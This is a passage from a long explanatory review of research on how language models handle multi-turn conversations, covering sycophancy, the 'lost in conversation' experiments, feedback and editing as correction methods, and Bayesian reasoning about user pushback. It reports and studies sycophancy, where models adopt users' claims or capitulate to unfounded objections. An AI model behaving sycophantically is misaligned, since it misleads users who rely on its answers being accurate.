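Users and developers can also tell a model not to be sycophantic. Dubois and colleagues found that this reduced sycophancy, but less than rewriting an assertion as a question did.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also bias it against the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models judge cases in which the user is one of the parties. Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured the user whatever the instruction. GPT-4.1 also favoured the user at first, but "Don't be sycophantic" turned it significantly against the user. A user with a good case would then do worse by saying which side was theirs.

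Shapira and colleagues found a related problem in newer models when they added system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) warning against sycophancy towards the user. The models then adopted fewer of the user's claims, but also fewer claims from sources that the prompt described as reliable, even though the warning did not mention those sources. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models). Half of the claims were correct, so a model that simply resists claims will also reject valid corrections. However, the averages combine right and wrong claims, so they do not show how often the models needlessly objected to users who were right.

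Asking for criticism does not guarantee useful criticism either. In *Contextual Drag*, failed solutions still misled reasoning models that had instructions to check them.

A user who wants an independent first answer can leave their opinion out of the request, asking for the price first and mentioning 100 only afterwards. But this also withholds correct opinions, which in Seo and colleagues' tests corrected about half of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong.

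## Giving information over several turns

Users also leave facts out of a request, often without noticing. A request is underspecified if it lacks something the model needs to answer it. For example, a shopper might ask what a coat will cost and mention only later that the shop calculates the price increase from the original price. A patient may not think to mention a symptom. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment in which participants had to relay a complete written problem to a model through a chat window. Participants relayed the whole problem only 34% of the time.

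People talk to each other this way too, since it saves effort and the listener can ask questions. But models seldom do. In another study that Laban and Hayashi cite, people were 15 times more likely than models to ask a follow-up question.

### The "lost in conversation" experiment

In May 2025, Laban and Hayashi measured how much giving information gradually harms a model's answers. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarizing long sets of documents. They split each instruction into pieces called shards. The first shard states the goal, and each later one adds one detail.

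In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The problem was given in five pieces, with the melting last. A model that answers before it receives that piece will probably answer three hours.

Each simulated conversation ran as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the pieces and began by sending the first one.
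2. The model under test replied however it liked. It had no warning that more information was coming.
3. The software checked whether the reply contained a full answer and, if so, scored it.
4. The simulated user picked the piece that best fitted the conversation, reworded it and sent it.
5. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

The researchers also gave the models each instruction in a single message, either in its original wording or as a bulleted list of all its pieces. They used the list to check whether the rewording alone lowers performance. They tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each condition.

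Models kept 95.1% of their original score on average when they received the pieces as a list, but lost 39% when the same pieces arrived one at a time. To calculate this relative loss, the researchers divided a model's score with gradual information by its score with the complete instruction for each task, then averaged the ratios. GPT-4.1's coding score, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6, so it kept 75% of its score on that task. Across all six tasks, it kept 62%. The caption of the paper's first figure gives the loss as 35% without defining it, but the table of results yields 39%.

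In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces instead of eight still caused the problem. It arises when later information changes the whole answer. The problem did not appear in a translation task where each message added two sentences, because the models could translate these without revising their earlier work.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model fails more problems every time or that it succeeds less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi calculated three measures for each instruction from its scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ over *N* runs, on a scale from 0 to 100:

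- average performance = (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₙ) / *N*
- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is thus roughly the best-case score, and unreliability is the gap between the best-case and worst-case scores. The researchers then averaged each measure over all instructions. The table shows an example adapted from the paper, with ten problems and ten runs of each.

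| Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions: nine problems always right, one always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Gradual, lower aptitude: six always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Gradual, lower reliability: three right in 6 runs of 10, six right in 7 of 10, one always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were more like the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction were typically 50 points apart. Models choose their words partly at random, but minimizing this randomness did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's unreliability was then 2.8 when it received complete instructions and still about 30 when it received them gradually.

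However, aptitude can miss a decline that users would notice. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, and on these a model gets full marks for aptitude on a problem even if it solves it in only two runs out of ten. Its success rate on every such problem could fall from ten in ten to two in ten without changing its aptitude. The finding does mean that one failed conversation is weak evidence that a model cannot solve the problem.

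### Three explanations

Laban and Hayashi's main explanation is that models answer too early and then build on that answer. In the coding and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Answers also grew longer as the conversations went on. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions, which suggests they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. These are correlations, and the problems on which models answer early may also be harder.

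In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one. They replaced all the earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) succeeded, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones (15%) failed. Some of these results would have changed on any second attempt. But in a check on 40 selected conversations, Qwen3-14B scored 36 points higher when it rewrote the last reply with the earlier replies replaced than when it rewrote it with them unchanged.

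The model's earlier replies cause many of the failures, but they also contain useful work. Blanking them raised the average score by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22 points on calling software tools but fell by 13 points on coding.

A second explanation is contextual inertia, a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning whether or not that reasoning was good. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. The ratings were about the same whether the conversation ended well or badly. GPT-4o also traced 70 to 90% of the wrong final answers to wrong or misleading earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the final turn.

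That range is probably too high for conversations in general. The researchers included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time with complete information, so new mistakes were less likely. The verdicts also come from a single model, and the paper's experiments used small open models. Still, Li and colleagues reversed 51% of failures, which is consistent with earlier replies playing a large role.

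The first two explanations overlap but suggest different fixes. If early answers are the problem, a model should wait for more information or ask for it. Waiting does not help if the user supplies everything at the start and changes a detail later, because the model then has to revise an answer that was reasonable at the time.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the blame on the exchange between user and model. Developers train models to be helpful, so it is reasonable for a model to guess what a typical user wants. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and simply sends the next detail, which the model may take as approval. The researchers split the model's task into two parts:

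P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

Liu and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to do a clear task from its ability to work out which task the user means. They argue that only the second suffers when users give information over several turns. They conclude that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem, because the information a user leaves out is not in the conversation.

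This argument explains the middle of a conversation but not the end. By the last turn, the simulated user has supplied every detail, and models given those details in a list do almost as well as models given the original instruction. So the models have the information but fail to use it properly. Intent mismatch can explain why a wrong guess goes unchallenged for several turns, but something like inertia is needed to explain why the model keeps the guess after the user has contradicted it.

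### Would a user who objects do better?

A real user who saw "three hours" might reply, "No, you've forgotten that some of them melt," but the simulated user just mentions the melting, so the experiment could exaggerate the loss. Laban and Hayashi expect it to understate the loss, because their simulated user always supplies all the information eventually and never gets confused or gives up. Potts and Sudhof's chat logs also show that many real users don't point out errors.

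The closest evidence on users who do speak up comes from a second set-up in Chen and colleagues' work on inertia. The user first states a whole maths problem with some wrong numbers, then corrects them one by one. Four small models solved between 59% and 81% of the problems this way, 3 to 12 percentage points more than when the user gave the details gradually. Corrections may be easier for models to use than additions, or it may help to have the whole problem from the start. However, these users were correcting their own numbers rather than the model's assumptions.

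Models still lose accuracy when users state a change openly. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulated users who add a detail, revise one or switch to a different request partway through. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with a single complete request. The tests included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

None of these experiments compared users who object to wrong assumptions with users who don't, using the same model and problems, so we don't know how much of the 39% loss a more critical user would avoid. I expect a real user who names the wrong assumption to do better than the simulated one, and a user who only writes "that's wrong" to gain less, because the model still has to find the mistake.

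### Restating, rewriting and repairing

Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation is going badly to start a new one and put everything they have said into the first message. The table shows how well this and other remedies worked for GPT-4o-mini on four of the tasks. The first three rows come from Laban and Hayashi's tests, and the last three from Liu and colleagues' tests.

| Remedy | Gradual information | With the remedy | Complete instruction |
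|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all earlier details in every message | 50.4 | 61.8 | 86.8 |
| Restate everything at the end of the same conversation | 50.4 | 66.5 | 86.8 |
| Restate everything in a new conversation | 50.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Summarize the conversation automatically | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 |
| Retrieve earlier facts with a memory system | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| Have a second model rewrite the request | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |

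Restating everything worked far better in a new conversation than in the old one. The user supplies the same information in both cases, so the 18-point difference is roughly the effect of keeping the old conversation in the context. For GPT-4o, the difference was 14 points.

The result for a new conversation comes from bulleted lists that were complete and accurate. Laban and Hayashi suggest that users who have lost track ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat, but the researchers did not measure how well this works. The weak result for automatic summaries is a reason for caution, since a summary can carry the model's guesses into the new conversation. Users can reduce this risk by deleting anything in the summary that they never said.

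The rewriting system guards against this. Liu and colleagues gave a model examples of failed conversations paired with the complete instructions, and had it write general rules for turning such conversations into complete instructions. One rule was to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. A second model then used the rules to rewrite each conversation as a single clear request. The rewriting also raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6, though the model had scored above 90 with complete instructions.

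Starting again also throws away the parts of the conversation that went well. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a system that tries to find and repair only the misunderstanding. Suppose a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant notes down "before 6 p.m." Later the user rejects the flight it suggests, but the rejection does not show which note is wrong. Loci estimates how likely the user is to want each remaining flight, then scores each note by the total probability of the flights it rules out.

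Say three flights are left, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A note about time rules out the first and third, and a note about price rules out the second and third. Each note's score is the total probability of the flights it rules out, so the time note scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and the price note scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The scores can add up to more than 1 because both notes may be wrong. Loci deletes a note with a very high score, checks a doubtful one with the user and keeps the rest.

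In conversations where misunderstandings arose naturally, Loci needed 46 to 79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than the best competing method. Loci needs a list of possible goals and a separate record of what the assistant has understood, neither of which an ordinary chat provides. A user can try something similar by asking the model to list its assumptions, but the researchers did not test this.

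Developers can also train models to handle information that arrives over several turns. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, first trained small models on examples of waiting or asking when information is missing. They then trained each model so that its final answer in a conversation matched the answer it would give if one message contained all the same details. When maths problems were given in stages, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the untrained model's accuracy when one message listed all the details (71.5%). Across five models, the training recovered 75 to 100% of the maths accuracy lost when details were spread over several turns. Simpler measures, such as an instruction to wait for all the information, helped little and sometimes made results worse.

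Chen and colleagues used a related method, which rewards a model for final answers that it would consider likely if it had all the information at once. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on maths problems given over several turns rose from 77% to 90%, and its accuracy also improved when users corrected earlier details. The results of both methods count against Liu and colleagues' claim that training cannot close the gap, since neither method taught the models anything about individual users. But the trained models were small, and the conversations followed the same artificial pattern as those in the original experiment.

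### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The gap has narrowed for some models but has not closed. In September 2026, Li and colleagues published results for five models on 627 split instructions from the original six tasks.

| Model | Average drop with gradual information (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

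GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Comparisons between papers are less reliable because their methods differ. GPT-4o's scores in Laban and Hayashi's experiment work out to a drop of about 28 points, compared with 19 in Li and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues scored only the last reply and set the randomness to its minimum, whereas Laban and Hayashi accepted a correct answer at any turn. Newer models also do not always do better than older ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 lost more than 40 points, while the older GPT-4o-mini lost 33.

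Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that could search a collection of documents before each reply. They split each of 750 questions that require several facts across several turns, and scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Average scores fell by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far. As in the original experiment, most of the change was in unreliability, which rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by 1.9 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, although its results varied more from run to run.

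Part of the loss in this study came from the search. A question broken into conversational clues makes a poor search query, even when all the clues arrive together. With a simple keyword search, this rewording alone caused a loss of 11.7 points. Sending the clues one at a time then recovered 5.2 of those points, because each message gave the system another chance to find the right document. But better search would not remove the whole gap, because the gradual conversations still scored 11.6 points lower when the system found all the necessary passages in both conditions.

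Results from other kinds of conversation are also mixed at best. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in a single turn. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on programs whose requirements changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. The largest losses usually came at the second or third turn, and the models rarely restored the lost behaviour without help.

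## Correcting an error by message or by editing the model's text

A model can make a mistake even when it has every fact it needs. How well a user's correction works depends on how much information it gives the model, and on whether the user sends it as a new message or makes it by editing the model's own text.

### How much a correction tells the model

Suppose the model has written that the price falls to 80, that the rise adds 20 and that the final price is 100. The user's correction can contain more or less information:

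| The correction tells the model | In the price example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That something is wrong | "100 is wrong." | Find the faulty step, fix it and redo the total |
| Which step is wrong | "The amount you added for the rise is wrong." | Work out the right amount and redo the total |
| What the right step is | "The rise is 20% of 80, so it adds 16." | Redo the total |

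The uptake rate, *u*, measures how well corrections work. It is the share of challenged wrong answers that the model then puts right. Most experiments report accuracy instead, but they usually challenge every wrong answer and leave the right ones alone. In that case, *u* follows from the accuracy before and after:

*u* = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, for example, the model has fixed 30 of its 40 wrong answers, and *u* is 0.75.

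*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps to suggest a fix as well as identify the error. GPT-5-mini, which could see the right answers, criticized the work of two small models over several turns. In one version it identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer, and in the other it only identified the error. The table shows accuracy by the last turn.

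| Model and test | First answer | Error identified | Error identified and fix suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 10.3% | 15.9% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, hard maths problems | 49.2% | 67.0% | 82.8% |

On the science questions, Qwen's uptake was 40% with a suggested fix and 6% without one. The gap was smaller in maths, where a model can often redo a step once told it is wrong. A science question may depend on a fact that a small model lacks, in which case telling it where the error is helps little.

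### Why models stop short of full marks

Even detailed corrections leave some errors in place. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models near-ideal feedback and measured how much the models improved. They tested three Llama models, as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks covered competition maths, trivia, exam questions in many subjects and five-digit multiplication.

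After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong. It was given the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but the software masked the answer before passing on the explanation. The model being tested then received all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each, and tried again, up to ten times. It stopped once it answered correctly, so scores could not fall with further attempts.

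The researchers compared the results with the accuracy of an ideal model that followed all the sound feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, then progress slowed sharply.

| Task | Where the models levelled off |
|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | The best models stayed 15 to 25% below the target. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%. |
| GPQA | The best models stayed 3 to 8% below the target. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5%. |
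| Five-digit multiplication | Both versions of Claude became almost perfect. |
| Multiplication under unfamiliar base-16 rules | No model got above 20%. |

When told just that its answer was wrong, Maverick reached only about 47% on AIME and 86% on GPQA. The GPQA score is surprisingly low, since a model that ruled out one of the four options after each failure would get every question right by its fourth attempt. Models often returned to the same one or two options instead.

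To check whether the feedback was at fault, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, examine the problems that Claude still got wrong after all its attempts. When Claude used extended reasoning, o4-mini attributed between 63% (on MMLU Pro, a broad exam) and 100% (on AIME) of these failures to Claude not following sound feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human labellers agreed with 96% of o4-mini's verdicts.

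One of the paper's examples of resistance is debatable, though. Llama 4 Scout kept answering "wheat" when asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). The benchmark's answer was a different crop, and the feedback was to think about which cereal came first. But historians often date the revolution from Norman Borlaug's wheat breeding in Mexico, so wheat is a defensible answer. In some cases that look like resistance, the model may therefore be right to keep its answer because the benchmark's is wrong.

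Three possible causes explained little of the models' resistance to correction. Resistance was not much greater on problems that needed more reasoning steps. The familiarity of a topic, measured by Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the trivia questions, did not matter either. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions themselves were not the cause.

Confidence did predict resistance. To measure it, the researchers sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped them by final answer and calculated the entropy:

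*H* = −Σ P(answer) × log P(answer)

The entropy *H* is 0 if all 50 samples give the answer 100, and about 0.69 if half give 100 and half give 96. Uptake was close to zero where entropy was lowest and reached 40 to 80% where it was high. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the models produced the 50 samples after receiving the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all 50 has already failed to use the correction.

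The models said that they understood the feedback in more than 95% of cases, and that they would update their view of the problem in more than 96%, but these assurances were not a reliable sign that they would correct their answers. It worked better to have the software force variety by drawing 25 new answers and discarding any that the model had already tried. This raised accuracy, though not to the target.

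These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models solve most AIME problems without help, so the plateau levels are out of date, but newer models could still be difficult to correct on the harder problems they fail.

### What feedback adds to a second attempt

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a model revise each criticized reply, once with the complaint and once without it. They left out matters of personal taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint.

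They also planted errors in good replies to 500 difficult requests. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users is missing its condition, so it deletes every user.

| Source of the error | Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
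| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

Don-Yehiya and her co-authors measured how much better a model does with feedback than without it, while Jiang and colleagues measured how far a model with feedback remains from the best possible result. Qwen3-8B's results on real complaints would support either paper, since feedback doubled the share of problems the model resolved but left 47% unresolved.

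The two studies also used different errors. One planted errors in otherwise good replies, and the revising model may already have been able to answer correctly. Jiang and colleagues used problems that the model had just failed to solve on its own. They also required a correct final answer, whereas a revision in the other study only had to address the complaint.

*RefineBench* (2026) offers some support for both views. Commercial models and open models with more than 70 billion parameters could nearly perfect their answers within five turns when told which parts were wrong, but smaller open models could not. The test scores answers against checklists, so its feedback can identify a missing item that a capable model only has to add. In a competition maths problem, by contrast, the model may be unable to do the step it got wrong.

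The figures are less certain for real complaints than for planted errors, because human labels agreed well with the judge on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but only weakly on real complaints (0.24).

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also offer an explanation for why Liu, Zhang and Choi's automatic scorer did not favour revisions based on complaints. They took cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, then asked a judge which of the two revisions was better. For Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the fixed one in 55% of cases with planted errors and 34% with real complaints. Models can evidently miss an improvement that a user would notice. But this judge was given only the original request, while the earlier scorer had access to the complaint, so the explanation may account for only part of the earlier result.

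### The same words in a different place

A correction's effect may also depend on where it appears in the context. Jiang and colleagues compared a single long prompt with a chat format and found little difference. But their chat format labeled the model's attempts as user messages and the feedback as assistant replies, the reverse of a normal conversation.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, tested the user's turn directly. They took failed solutions to competition maths problems and proceeded as follows:

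1. They cut off each solution partway through and discarded the rest.
2. They added a short text, either as part of the model's own writing or as a new message from the user.
3. They let the model carry on and checked its final answer.

Adding "Solve with a different way." to the model's own writing did no better than adding "Wait" or even "turtle", and all three gave results close to those with no added text. The same texts worked substantially better as a user message. The researchers suggest that a few words after a long stretch of reasoning look like more reasoning, while a new turn marks them as an outside instruction.

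The researchers then built a system that detects solutions that are probably wrong, chooses where to cut them, and adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." Across four models and six maths tests, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. This gain reflects the effect of the whole system, including its choice of where to cut. Some of it probably came from helping models finish within the length limit, which long solutions often hit. When the researchers doubled the limit, the system's lead over the best competing method shrank from 16.2 to 4.9 percentage points.

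The message named no error, so this experiment tested asking a model to reconsider rather than telling it what to fix. Each model also had the advantage of a clean cut, which a user who replies to a finished answer does not get.

### Editing the faulty step

Unlike a message, an edit removes the mistake from the context. In Choi and colleagues' method, the user corrects the faulty step, deletes whatever depends on it and lets the model continue from there. In the price example, the user would change "adds 20" to "adds 16" and delete the sentence that gives the total as 100. The model then finishes a reply that is correct so far.

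The comparison used five open models and five benchmarks covering maths, science, general knowledge, programming and logic puzzles. GPT-5-mini stood in for the human editor. Editing the model's text beat sending messages with every model on every benchmark. It also used fewer tokens, because the conversation did not grow with each correction and the model wrote only the part after the edit.

An edit changes both the text and where it appears. To separate these effects, the researchers also sent the edited reply to the model as a user message, keeping the whole earlier conversation in context. The table shows accuracy by the last turn.

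| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Gemma 3 4B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Gemma 3 4B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism in a message | 86.2% | 82.8% | 46.0% | 27.0% |
| Edited reply in a message | 85.8% | 84.6% | 61.1% | 51.6% |
| Model continues from the edited reply | 92.8% | 87.6% | 69.1% | 53.2% |

For Gemma on GPQA, nearly all the benefit came from having the corrected text, wherever it appeared, while for Qwen on maths, all the benefit came from continuing directly from that text. These figures may understate what a careful person could achieve, since a check found that only 41% of GPT-5-mini's edits to Gemma's maths solutions were appropriate. GPT-5-mini often fixed an error only partly or deleted too much.

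The logic puzzles show in more detail what goes wrong with messages, because each puzzle is a grid and the researchers could follow every cell from one turn to the next. With messages, models kept more than 90% of their correct cells. But as the conversation went on, they fixed fewer of the cells that the feedback named, and the share of other wrong cells that they fixed eventually fell below 10%. Removing the older history made it easier for some models to fix errors beyond those named, but they also lost more correct cells. A long history seems to encourage models to copy their earlier answers, which preserves both correct cells and errors.

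Fifteen people who had each written at least one academic paper in English also used messages, edits or a mixture of the two to improve a model's summaries of papers they knew well. They rated editing above messages on all five questions, with the largest difference in how tiring the work was. Several complained that after a message the model repeated a mistake or undid changes they had already accepted. They rated the mixture highest. They found messages better for restructuring a text and for problems they did not know how to fix themselves, and edits better for details. These are opinions about summaries, so they do not show that people's edits make reasoning more accurate.

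### Editing and then starting afresh

*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lets users edit the reasoning, but the model does not continue from the edited text. The software compares the two versions, highlights the user's changes and removes most of what followed them. It also trims filler and hides numbers in the parts it keeps, to discourage the model from repeating its old answer. A second model condenses the result, and the original model receives it with the question in a fresh session.

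The main test used 20,000 difficult problems in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. Software with access to the solutions played the user.

| Method | First answer | After one correction | After up to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 54.15% | 65.18% | 80.35% |
| Edits | 54.15% | 74.89% | 86.69% |

After one correction, uptake was 24% with messages and 45% with edits. After four, it was 57% and 71%, so the gap narrowed from 21 to 14 percentage points. Editing reportedly used about 40% fewer tokens, but the conversations it was compared with included their full history each time.

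The method also helped GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. With Claude, the share of corrections that fixed the step in question rose from 71% to 83%. Neither messages nor edits helped much when the model had misread an image. In a check on 200 problems that the model had failed at first, students reached the right answer within four rounds on 172 and the simulated user on 150. The simulation therefore does not seem to have overstated how well the method works.

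### Do these results conflict?

Jeon and colleagues found that text works better in a user message than in the model's own writing, while Choi and colleagues found the opposite. The most important difference between the studies is probably what the text contained. Models learn to take instructions from users, and "Solve with a different way." is an instruction. "The rise adds 16" is a step in an argument, which a model can build on without being told to.

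Nam and colleagues' experiment with controversial claims fits this reading. The opposite view swayed models more when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Models seem to respond to what the user writes but treat their own text as already settled.

The comparisons also differed in what else the model could read. Jeon and colleagues discarded the end of the failed solution in both conditions. Choi and colleagues discarded the old errors when the model continued from the edit but kept them when the edited reply arrived as a message. Some of the advantage of continuing may therefore come from the cleaner context. *Deep Interaction* uses a user message and still beats ordinary messages, which also suggests that removing the error matters. None of the three papers includes the experiment that would settle the question, which would give the model the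 same corrected step once as a message in a fresh session and once as text to continue. Jeon and colleagues also used reasoning models with long traces, while Choi and colleagues used ordinary chat models.

Many users cannot edit a model's reply. Most providers do not let anyone continue from altered text, which is why Choi and colleagues could not test commercial models. But a user can approximate *Deep Interaction* by copying the correct part of the reply into a new chat, adding the corrected step after it and asking the question again.

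### Changing the reasoning or the plan midway

Users may also want to step in before the model answers. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a prototype called Hippo that displays DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace as a tree of topics. Users can add, change, delete or regenerate any part of the tree, and the model then writes its final answer from the revised tree.

Hippo also pauses to prompt the user for information. If the trace for a travel question includes uncertainty about the budget, for example, the user can specify the budget before the reasoning continues. An early version paused at every step, which demanded too much attention, so the final version pauses only where the user's situation or preferences matter.

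Sixteen people tried Hippo and a simpler system that showed the trace as editable plain text. They asked about personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help. Their sense of control was higher with Hippo (5.75 versus 4.19 on a seven-point scale), as was their awareness of the model's assumptions (6.25 versus 4.69). Satisfaction with the final answer was also higher (6.06 versus 5.50), but the difference was not statistically significant. The dilemmas have no right answers, so the study could not measure accuracy.

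All the participants responded when Hippo paused for their input, but they rarely changed the reasoning at other times. With the plain text, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions. One participant knew that editing was possible but said, "I don't know where to start." Pausing solves part of this problem by showing users where to give input. However, Hippo pauses where the model lacks information about the user, so it would not pause for a confident mistake in arithmetic. Pauses can also reduce trust. One participant thought less of the model because it asked for confirmation so often.

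Zhou and colleagues would like models to pause after every step for approval or correction, but current models are not built to work that way. Coding agents offer a coarser version of this. Claude Code, for example, can write a plan for the user to revise before it changes any files. Reviewing the plan is a good time to catch misunderstandings, which were a common cause of trouble in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. The user still has to check the code, because the agent can make mistakes in carrying out a sound plan.

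### Finding the error first

All these methods depend on someone knowing where the error is. In the accuracy experiments, errors were usually identified by software that had access to the right answers. Real users have to find errors themselves, sometimes with displays designed to help. If they challenge only some of the wrong answers, the gain shrinks in proportion. In *Deep Interaction*, one round of editing raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points when every wrong answer was challenged. A user who noticed three errors in ten would gain about 6 points, assuming the model corrected the same share of the answers challenged.

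Editing is harder for the user than sending a message, because the user must find the error and usually know the right step as well. A user can write "That can't be right" on a suspicion alone. Editing also gives the model less opportunity to disagree. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a mistaken edit and then invent a justification for the result. A user who changes a correct "adds 16" to "adds 20" is likely to get 100 back, with an explanation that the two percentages cancel.

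## Disagreeing without new information

A user who can't say what is wrong with an answer can still push back with "Are you sure?" or "I don't think that's right." Suppose the model has calculated that the shop's final price is 96, and the shopper replies only, "That can't be right."

The model can hold firm at 96 or capitulate and switch to 100. If it first answered 100 and the objection leads it to redo the sum and get 96, the change is a warranted revision. Shapira and colleagues argue that a revision is warranted if the support available at the time justifies it, whether or not the new answer is right, since the model has no answer key. By this standard, a model can reasonably give up a correct answer or give up a wrong one by luck.

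### When a challenge should change an answer

Even an objection without a reason is evidence if the user objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Take a question with two possible answers, and let *p* be the model's accuracy, the share of its first answers that are right. The user challenges a share *d* of the wrong answers (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the right ones (the false alarm rate). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a challenged answer is right is

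*pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

A model that cannot check its work should therefore keep its answer if *p* × *f* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*, and change it if *p* × *f* is smaller.

A model can change its answer under pushback without being sycophantic. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right (*p* = 0.8) and the user challenges 60% of the wrong answers (*d* = 0.6), which makes 12 challenges. If the user also challenges 20% of the right answers, that adds 16 challenges. A challenged answer is then right in 16 of 28 cases, or 57%, and the model should keep its answer. If the user challenges only 10% of the right answers, a challenged answer is right in 8 of 20 cases, or 40%, and the model should switch.

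The capitulation rate *c* is the share of challenged right answers that the model gives up. It can make a sensible policy look bad. A model that always switched its answer when the careful user challenged it would have a capitulation rate of 100%, but it would get 12 of the 20 challenged questions right instead of 8.

The case for switching is weaker when there are more options. If the original answer has a 40% chance of being right and the other three are equally likely, each of those has a 20% chance, so the original is still the best choice. A model that can check its work also has better information than its average accuracy. If it is 99% sure the answer is 96 after redoing the sum, a challenge from the careful user lowers its confidence only to 94%.

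A model has no direct measure of *d* and *f* for a given user. Researchers who study pushback usually challenge every answer, so both rates are 1 and the challenge carries no information. The model can then improve its answer only by checking its work again. But it cannot detect that the objections are automatic, so a response that would be sensible with a careful user counts against it.

### What a flip rate mixes together

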